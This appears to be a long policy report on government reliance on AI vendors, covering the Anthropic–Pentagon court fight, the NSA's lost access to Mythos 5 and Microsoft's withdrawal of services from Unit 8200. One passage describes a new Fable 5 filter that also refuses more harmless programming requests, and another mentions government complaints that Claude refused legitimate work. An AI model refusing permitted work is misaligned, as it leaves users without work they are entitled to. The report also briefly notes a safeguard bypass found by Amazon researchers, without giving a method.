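Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and had seen no malice on Anthropic's part, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her dissent concerned the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic fit the definition, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

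Both laws begin with a list of dangers that supports her reading. Sabotage and malicious functions are hostile acts, and a restriction that the vendor publishes and the customer knows about looks like neither. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

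The majority's reading also reaches well beyond Anthropic. Every maker of a frontier model decides in training what the model will refuse, so if that influence is enough to justify exclusion, an agency could exclude any of them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the result troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, is hardly neutral, but the uncertainty is real. Anthropic told Lin that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Another company's board might decide that government work is not worth the risk, which would leave agencies with fewer vendors.

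The judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to such measures, because private negotiations had stayed respectful and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. She was judging a wider set of actions than Katsas was, including the president's order and the commercial ban, which look much more like punishment than an ordinary decision to change suppliers. Even so, the same officials designated Anthropic under both Title 10 and Title 41 in the same week, and it is difficult to believe that their motives differed between the two.

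### Whether the order bound the CIA

Both designations covered the Pentagon's systems and contracts, not the CIA's purchases. They applied to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, although news reports in April said the agency had begun to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The president's order covered the CIA, since it applied to "EVERY Federal Agency". It was in force from 27 February until Lin's injunction of 26 March. In early April the administration told the court that it had taken steps to let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). So the CIA was probably free to use Claude when Ellis spoke on 9 April.

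Lin's account of how the government carried out the order names the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and several others, but not the CIA. Agencies do not always wait for a legal obligation before acting, and the CIA might well have avoided Anthropic even after the injunction. The president can fire its leaders, and Lin's ruling did not require it to buy from the company.

The public evidence that the CIA used Claude is indirect. Lin found that "U.S. intelligence and defense agencies" had used it since 2024, and Amodei said that the intelligence community had deployed it extensively, but neither named the CIA. The agency probably tried the model, since several of its sister agencies were using it on secret networks, but no official has confirmed that it did or said what it used the model for.

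The designation could still have affected the CIA through its contractors. A company such as Palantir serves both the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. The Section 4713 designation bars the company from using Claude on Pentagon work, and it may prefer to remove the model everywhere instead of maintaining two versions of its software. The CIA would then lose a product it could legally buy.

### The case for each side

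The government's case for "any lawful use" rests on the principle that elected governments, not companies, should decide what the state may do. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can restrict its use of a decisive military technology. Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. The company's limits are also vague, so someone has to decide how many people make surveillance "mass" and how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous. Officials object to arguing with a supplier over individual operations. Michael said Anthropic had proposed exactly that at a meeting in December, when it told the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception.

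Anthropic replies that it never claimed to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that these belong to the Pentagon, "not private companies", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. It had declined to supply its product for two uses, but the Pentagon remained free to use another company's product for them, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon also said it had no plans for either use, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. Officials could answer that they were defending a principle, and that accepting two limits invites a third. Their lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

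The argument from democracy also depends on the elected branches having made a decision. Where Congress has not legislated on AI surveillance, a supplier that refuses is not overriding a decision by the voters' representatives. This supports Anthropic's position on surveillance more than its position on weapons, where it objected that the product did not work well enough.

Anthropic argues first that a business is free to choose what it sells and on what terms. A chemical company can refuse to supply an execution chamber, and few people would accuse it of taking control of the justice system. Anthropic also says it knows better than its customers how its models fail. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military.

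The government has a good answer to the claim of expertise. The Pentagon tests models itself and knows far more than a software company about how reliable a weapon must be. A vendor can warn that its product is unfit for a task and let the customer bear the risk. The government answers the claim about the freedom to refuse by arguing that Anthropic was not an ordinary seller. When one company supplies the only model on the classified networks, its refusal prevents everyone there from using a frontier model for the task, which is close to a veto.

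But that answer weakens once a second company's model is ready. If Michael gets his redundancy, the Pentagon can respond to Anthropic's refusal by using another product, and it has less reason to coerce or punish the company. Buying from several vendors would therefore protect the suppliers' freedom as well as the government's.

Other suppliers could still set the same limits, since some of their staff share Anthropic's concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Ma reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

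Both sides agreed that the Pentagon did not have to buy Claude. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline the product, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Lawfare listed the ordinary tools for doing so: ending contracts for convenience, not renewing them, and telling prime contractors not to use Anthropic on particular jobs. The CIA could carry out Ellis's plan with these tools alone.

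## How the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems in the spring of 2026, one of its agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), was starting to use a newer Anthropic model. The NSA spies abroad and helps protect secret government networks, and both jobs give it reason to look for software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos models were exceptionally good at finding them. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newest of these models, Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department restricted who could use it.

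### An exception to the Pentagon's ban

Anthropic announced the first of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, two days before Ellis spoke. The company considered it too dangerous to sell openly, because criminals and hostile states could use it to break into computers. Instead, as *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. One early find was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

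On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing with Anthropic how federal agencies might use the model. Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, and one of them said other parts of the Pentagon were too. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies and essential services, did not have the model.

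At this stage Anthropic had the kind of power that Ellis objected to, because it chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, then the only known model of its kind.

The NSA first used the model on its own systems and then began looking for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. By June it was reportedly also exploring offensive uses. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's anonymously sourced report, says about six Anthropic engineers were at the agency helping it use Mythos for intelligence work. Nobody has confirmed that the NSA used the model in live operations.

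The engineers' presence was awkward for the Pentagon, which was telling two courts that Anthropic's influence over its models endangered national security. It also made the NSA more dependent on Anthropic, since a break with the company would mean losing the engineers as well as the model.

The legal basis for the exception is unclear. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, officials said in August that the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, although the Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code. The designation restricts the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, so free credits might have let the NSA use the model without a purchase, but this is a guess. The practical reason is clearer, as a senior official who had recently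 left the government told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Other agencies also wanted the model, but they complained that the rules on using it were unclear. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that the White House had said nothing on the matter since a court blocked its ban on Anthropic's products. Officials who adopted Mythos therefore risked another change in policy, which came on 12 June.

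### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

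Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government testing before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department instead used its existing export powers to impose a licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had already released.

Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

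The government had at least two worries, neither of them related to the NSA. Researchers at Amazon, which was a Glasswing partner and sold Claude through its cloud, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials also feared that Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

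Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the Amazon technique revealed only minor flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the release of Fable 5 reckless (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quoted a less partisan critic, the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

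Girnus has a point, because Anthropic itself had argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. But a response to such a danger should include a stated reason and an orderly process, and the letter contained neither.

### What the NSA lost

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One source said some analysts learned on Friday 19 June, a week after Anthropic disabled the model for its customers, that they would lose access. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

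The week's delay suggests that the NSA's access did not work like an ordinary customer's. The agency may have had its own copy of the model, or officials may have taken a week to decide how the order applied to the agency. A US official told Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, that the NSA's red teams, who attack its networks with permission to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. This suggests that the problem was legal as well as technical.

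The wording of Lutnick's letter did not forbid the NSA from using the model, because the order restricted foreigners and the agency hires only US citizens. The NSA seems to have lost Mythos 5 as a side effect, because the agency depended on a company and a programme that also served foreigners. A copy on the agency's own network, maintained by American staff, might have stayed available under the order, but such arrangements were still new. After Mythos Preview appeared, the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, set up a joint task force to assess how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks, The Decoder reported.

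The loss may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Mythos 5 was three days old when the order came, and the NSA had done most of its work since April with Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. If the agency kept the older model, it lost only an upgrade, though the official's remark about the red teams suggests that some staff lost more.

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. The remark made the story sound more alarming, and some people online took it to mean that the model had escaped control or attacked the government.

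KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that the test was authorised. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run it together under Project Glasswing. The official said the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. Even this milder account explains why the NSA wanted to keep the model, since someone had to find the remaining weaknesses before a foreign service did.

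### When access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. He listed them in an annex to his letter, but it is unclear from published reports whether the NSA was among them. He also reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic announced the next day that it had restored access.

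The NSA could therefore have regained Mythos 5 as early as 26 June, two weeks after the order, and the export controls no longer blocked its access after 30 June. If its analysts kept the model until 19 June, they may have been without it for only about a week. The exact date the NSA regained access is not public.

There is good but indirect evidence that the NSA regained access to Mythos 5. In mid-August the New York Times reported that the agency was using versions of Mythos to test US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Later that month Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* described the agency's loss of Mythos 5 as temporary. Neither report specified that the NSA was using Mythos 5 by then.

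Anthropic made concessions while the government was reviewing the models. It promised officials earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power to help test them. It also trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests, especially in everyday programming. The government's lawyers were complaining in court that Claude refused legitimate work, while pressure from another department led Anthropic to make a model refuse more of it.

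### Whose whims?

The case is a poor fit for Ellis's warning about the whims of a company. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Mythos 5, but stopped because the government ordered it to restrict the model. If anyone behaved unpredictably, it was the administration, whose decisions on AI The New York Times described as "driven more by whim and influence than an articulated set of principles". The paper's other examples included a July letter from the Air Force telling contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, the Air Force told them they could disregard the instruction for now.

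Ellis's defenders could answer that Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone, when the order covered only foreigners. The NSA knows its employees' nationality, so the company might have found a way to keep serving it. This criticism is fair for the weeks that followed but weak for the first night, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties and many of the people who would normally run the service could no longer access the models.

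Someone who shares Sacks's opinion could also argue that Anthropic provoked the order by releasing Fable 5 too soon or choosing the wrong partners. If so, the company would be a risky supplier, because its mistakes can lead a government to cut off its customers' access. That would not mean Anthropic was trying to control what an intelligence agency did, which was Ellis's complaint.

### Would a second vendor have helped?

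The order named two models from one company, so the NSA could have kept using another company's model. It is less clear how well that model would have done the work. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

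Both groups had an interest in the view they took. The experts wanted the government to lift the order, which was easier to justify if Mythos was nothing special. The NSA officials were defending an exception to their own department's ban. A second model would probably have let the red teams continue at a slower pace if the agency had already approved it and connected it to the right systems.

Two weeks after the order, a second vendor would have offered less protection against losing access. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners the government had approved. Washington had asked for the limit, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). For a few days, the government was deciding who could use the newest models from both companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive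 safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

This was a greater danger to agencies with less influence than the NSA, which would probably be near the top of any government list. It was not a common-cause loss for the NSA. GPT-5.6 was released to the public in July but did not reach federal customers through OpenAI's approved government service until August. Foreign governments had even less influence than those agencies.

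The government has since extended its control over new models, and the NSA helps exercise it. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It also asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress.

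Buying from all three companies cannot protect an agency against a request like that. The NSA is better placed than most agencies because it takes part in these decisions and can argue for an exception before a restriction takes effect. The June executive order has the NSA's director decide which models qualify for government testing. The CIA has no equivalent role, so a second vendor could matter more to Ellis than to the NSA.

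In May, before the Mythos order, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told the New York Times that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying too heavily on one AI company, even one that seemed ahead of its competitors. By this reasoning, it matters little whether a model becomes unavailable because of a dispute with its maker or a letter from the Commerce Department. By August, Pentagon officials said they had replaced Claude on almost all the classified systems that had used it, and had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

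Michael is right that the NSA would have been better off in June with a tested alternative. His argument is a weaker criticism of the agency's decision in April, when no other company was known to offer a similar model. The NSA could depend on Anthropic or do without such a model, and even the Pentagon's leaders let it depend on the company.

The Pentagon's ban may also have made the NSA's access easier to lose. An ordinary contract for a copy of Mythos on a classified network might have given the red teams a right to use it that did not depend on Project Glasswing, but the designation was an obstacle to such a contract. An agency that used five vendors on similarly informal terms could lose access to any of them just as easily.

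Clearer rules for the government's own orders would address the cause more directly. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models, and urged it to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A clause in Lutnick's letter allowing Anthropic to keep serving US security agencies would have helped the NSA in June more than a contract with OpenAI, because its analysts could have kept using the same model.

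### "All the models"

The NSA responded by seeking more suppliers. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August. He said the agency was talking to the companies that make frontier models, but did not name them or reveal which models the NSA was using.

Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean several things. An order like the one in June could cut off a company-controlled service overnight. A copy inside a government network would be safer, although officials might still decide they were no longer allowed to use it. Access for security testing might not let analysts use the model in their daily work. The voluntary testing programme, in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, also leaves out open-weight models. The NSA can download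 those, though many come from Chinese companies.

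## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli intelligence unit

The Pentagon gave up Claude and parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 because of decisions in Washington, but an Israeli spy agency lost services because a company withdrew them. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and is Israel's nearest equivalent to the NSA. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that no American technology company had previously cut off services to the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

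The main product was Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage and computing service, not a frontier model. Relying on a vendor for storage is in one respect a deeper dependence than relying on it for a model, because an agency that keeps its files on the vendor's machines can lose the files as well as the tools.

### What the newspapers alleged

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. It alleged that Unit 8200 had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of daily phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about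 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units.

The unit had gone to Microsoft because its own servers could not hold the calls of an entire population. Before that, it could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, it typically kept everyone's calls for about a month, so officers could listen to the earlier calls of a person who had only just attracted their interest. Sources said officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several insisted that it had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

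How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel. According to internal records, Nadella supported gradually moving up to 70 per cent of the unit's data, including top secret material, to Azure. Microsoft said he attended the meeting for ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. But its engineers worked with the unit daily on security, and the documents suggest they understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files.

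In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Some people in the unit disliked storing secrets abroad, and one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper. Sariel went ahead anyway. The ministry was right that Israel could lose the service, but it expected a foreign government, not Microsoft, to cut it off.

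### Microsoft's two reviews

In May 2025, after earlier press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) had already announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or had broken the terms of service. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

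On 15 August, nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. While the review was still under way, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

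Smith did not say which elements the evidence supported, and he did not write that the unit had broken the rules. But about a week before the announcement, Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service, according to sources who spoke to The Guardian and whose account appeared in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

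Microsoft based the withdrawal on its rule against using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, it had summarised its terms as prohibiting uses that harm people or affect them in any way the law forbids. The Israeli military maintains that it complies with international law and could use that argument to dispute a rule against unlawful harm, but the rule against mass surveillance applies even where the surveillance is legal.

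Smith said Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. Anthropic later defended a narrower limit against the Pentagon, one that protected only Americans. Because the CIA works mainly abroad, a vendor applying Microsoft's rule could object to much more of the agency's ordinary work than one applying Anthropic's.

Microsoft disabled only "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company still supplies the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

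The investigators never looked at the stored data because Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files in this kind of investigation. They relied instead on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. Such records can show that a customer is renting an enormous amount of storage, but not that the files are phone calls. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which was based partly on sources who had information that Microsoft could not access.

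Microsoft therefore enforced its rule only after people had leaked the unit's secrets to journalists. Leaks can harm an operation directly, and for any intelligence agency with a similar contract, they can also prompt the vendor to enforce a term it previously had no way to check.

### Where the data went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's report, more than a month before Microsoft disabled the services, according to the newspaper's sources. They put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. Transferring that much in a week would require an average of about 13 gigabytes a second, so the unit probably had storage ready for the data.

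Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's questions, and neither has publicly confirmed the transfer. The transfer is plausible because the army was already storing other data with Amazon. The unit could have expanded its storage with an existing supplier, which is much faster than finding and vetting a new one.

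A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post (2025) that the cut-off was not harming operations, and the newspaper added that the military had its own surveillance capabilities long before it used Microsoft's. The defence ministry told All Israel News that it had acted "to ensure there would be no harm". These officials had reason to play down any loss, since admitting one would have encouraged campaigners to pressure other vendors. Israel Hayom, however, reported that analysts expected no paralysis but thought intelligence analysis might become less efficient for a while, and that moving to another provider would take time and technical work.

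Both accounts could be true of different parts of the system. Recordings can be copied to another company's computers unchanged. But Azure had also supplied computing power and AI models for searching and analysing the material, and Microsoft's engineers had built its security to the unit's requirements. The unit would have had to replace or rebuild these. No public evidence shows how long this took or whether officers permanently lost any capability.

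The unit also benefited from about six weeks' warning between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's action. If Microsoft had discovered the archive by itself and closed the account that day, a contract with Amazon would have provided space for new recordings but would not have recovered the old ones. A second supplier protects stored intelligence only if the agency keeps a copy with it or has time to make one.

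### A contract that forbids a cut-off

Israel had negotiated stronger terms with Google and Amazon, which provide cloud services to its government agencies and military under Project Nimbus, a deal with an initial term of seven years. In October 2025, a +972 Magazine investigation republished by The Wire cited Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the documents, the two companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service, and must secretly alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data.

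Google disputes this description. It said in a response quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that its policies governed the contract and that it would never evade its legal obligations. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) had already reported that the company's general terms did not cover the deal. Two sets of documents now contradict Google's account, so the reported ban on restrictions is fairly credible.

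By contrast, Microsoft said it served the defence ministry on the same standard commercial terms as any other customer. If Unit 8200 moved its archive to Amazon under the Nimbus contract, it gained a promise that Microsoft had never made. That protection would come from the wording of the contract rather than the number of suppliers.

### Who should hold the switch?

Smith defended the decision as an ordinary commercial one. He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. The defence ministry had accepted the terms and could store its recordings elsewhere, and apparently did. Microsoft later said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms.

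In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Yotam Berger (2025), a doctoral researcher at Stanford Law School, made a broader case for such decisions. Berger argued that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and that internal watchdogs could not be relied on to restrain Unit 8200 after it failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A company that supplies the infrastructure may therefore be the only effective outside check on surveillance.

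It is also hard to answer Berger by saying that elected officials should decide, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli government that records their calls. But every foreign intelligence service spies mainly on people who cannot vote for its government. Anyone who accepts this argument for restricting the Israeli unit has to explain why it would not also let a vendor restrict the CIA, perhaps by pointing to the scale of the collection or to Israel's military control of the territory.

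In *Microsoft's kill switch threatens Israel's national security*, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a senior fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre, opposed giving a foreign company the power to shut off Israeli systems. She focused on who controlled the systems rather than on the ethics of the surveillance. Even if Israel requires servers to be on its own soil, a company abroad may still be able to turn them off. She warned that the same could happen to battlefield command systems, airport security and the app that warns civilians of air raids. She argued that Israel should therefore build its own capacity or obtain "ironclad contractual guarantees".

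Her point about local servers is sound, and easy to overlook when governments advertise national data centres. Her examples are less persuasive, because Microsoft ended a surveillance project and deliberately left the country's cyber defences alone. Nothing suggests any company considered blocking air raid warnings. She also wrote that Google's and Amazon's acceptable-use rules applied to Nimbus, but the contract published the following month appears to contradict this.

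Berger shared some of her concern. A company that objects to surveillance in its cloud might next object to a spy agency's use of Word or Windows, and agencies that fear this may stop using private suppliers. He suggested that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions. For Israel, however, that would only shift power over its access to these services from a foreign company to a foreign government.

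Microsoft's decision was not a whim in the ordinary sense, because the company applied a general rule, took seven weeks to announce the decision and limited what it disabled. Yet it had cleared the same customer in May and reversed itself under pressure from the press, employees and investors. A unit that read the terms in 2022 could have known that Microsoft might object, but could not have known when it would.

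### What has happened since

In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company checks its customers' human rights records, The National (2026) reported. In May 2026 Microsoft said the head of its Israeli business would leave. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that local media had linked the departure to violations of the company's ethics code. The article's sources said the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv, some of whom had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists.

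The inquiry ended in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, clearer guidance for employees and an anonymous way to report concerns. It will also review how it manages employees who hold foreign governments' security clearances. Customers may forbid these employees to share information that headquarters needs to enforce the company's rules.

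More important for customers, Microsoft will also periodically review how its policies apply to sensitive projects when the work or the political situation changes. An agency might reasonably conclude that this makes the company's decisions less predictable, since approval at the start of a contract may not last until the end. Microsoft presents its reforms as making its decisions more predictable.

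Critics think Microsoft has done too little. On 7 December 2026, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that two advocacy groups, citing whistleblower evidence, had linked data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) says that a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts the same day. The privacy complaint could bring in the Dutch authorities, which is closer to what the Justice Ministry feared in 2022.

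### How the CIA's position differs

An American company would take a much greater risk by cutting off the CIA than Microsoft took by cutting off services to Unit 8200. Israel had little power over Microsoft beyond taking its business away, and Microsoft expected the partnership with the unit to earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small amount for a company its size. The US government can legislate, issue orders and threaten prosecution, and the president's June 2026 memorandum already requires security agencies to guard against vendors shutting off their services.

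The CIA may also have a technical advantage over Unit 8200. Microsoft could disable the unit's services because it ran the computers, but the CIA can have models installed on its own classified networks.

American law gives the CIA less protection against refusals to sell. A vendor that dislikes what it reads about the agency can decline the next contract or withhold its next model, unless the government is willing to compel it. An order from Washington, like the one that ended the NSA's access to Mythos 5, could affect both the CIA and Unit 8200.

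## The Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies

The Pentagon was already recruiting several AI vendors when Ellis called for them in April 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had held contracts worth up to $200 million each since July 2025, the same ceiling as Anthropic's, according to CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office. But those contracts paid for prototypes and did not put the three companies' models on classified networks. In mid-February 2026, an official warned in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". President Trump banned the company twelve days later, before any replacement was ready.

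### From one company to eight

The Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on 27 February, the day of the ban. News of xAI's deal to put Grok on classified systems had come out on 23 February, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat.

A larger group of companies followed on 1 May. The Department of War's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for secret data in the cloud, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

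Only three of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, make closed frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the cloud computing that models run on, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not released a model to the public by July, and Warren asked Hegseth why he had chosen it. The agreements would therefore take the Pentagon from one closed frontier model on its classified networks to three, a large improvement for a buyer worried about losing one.

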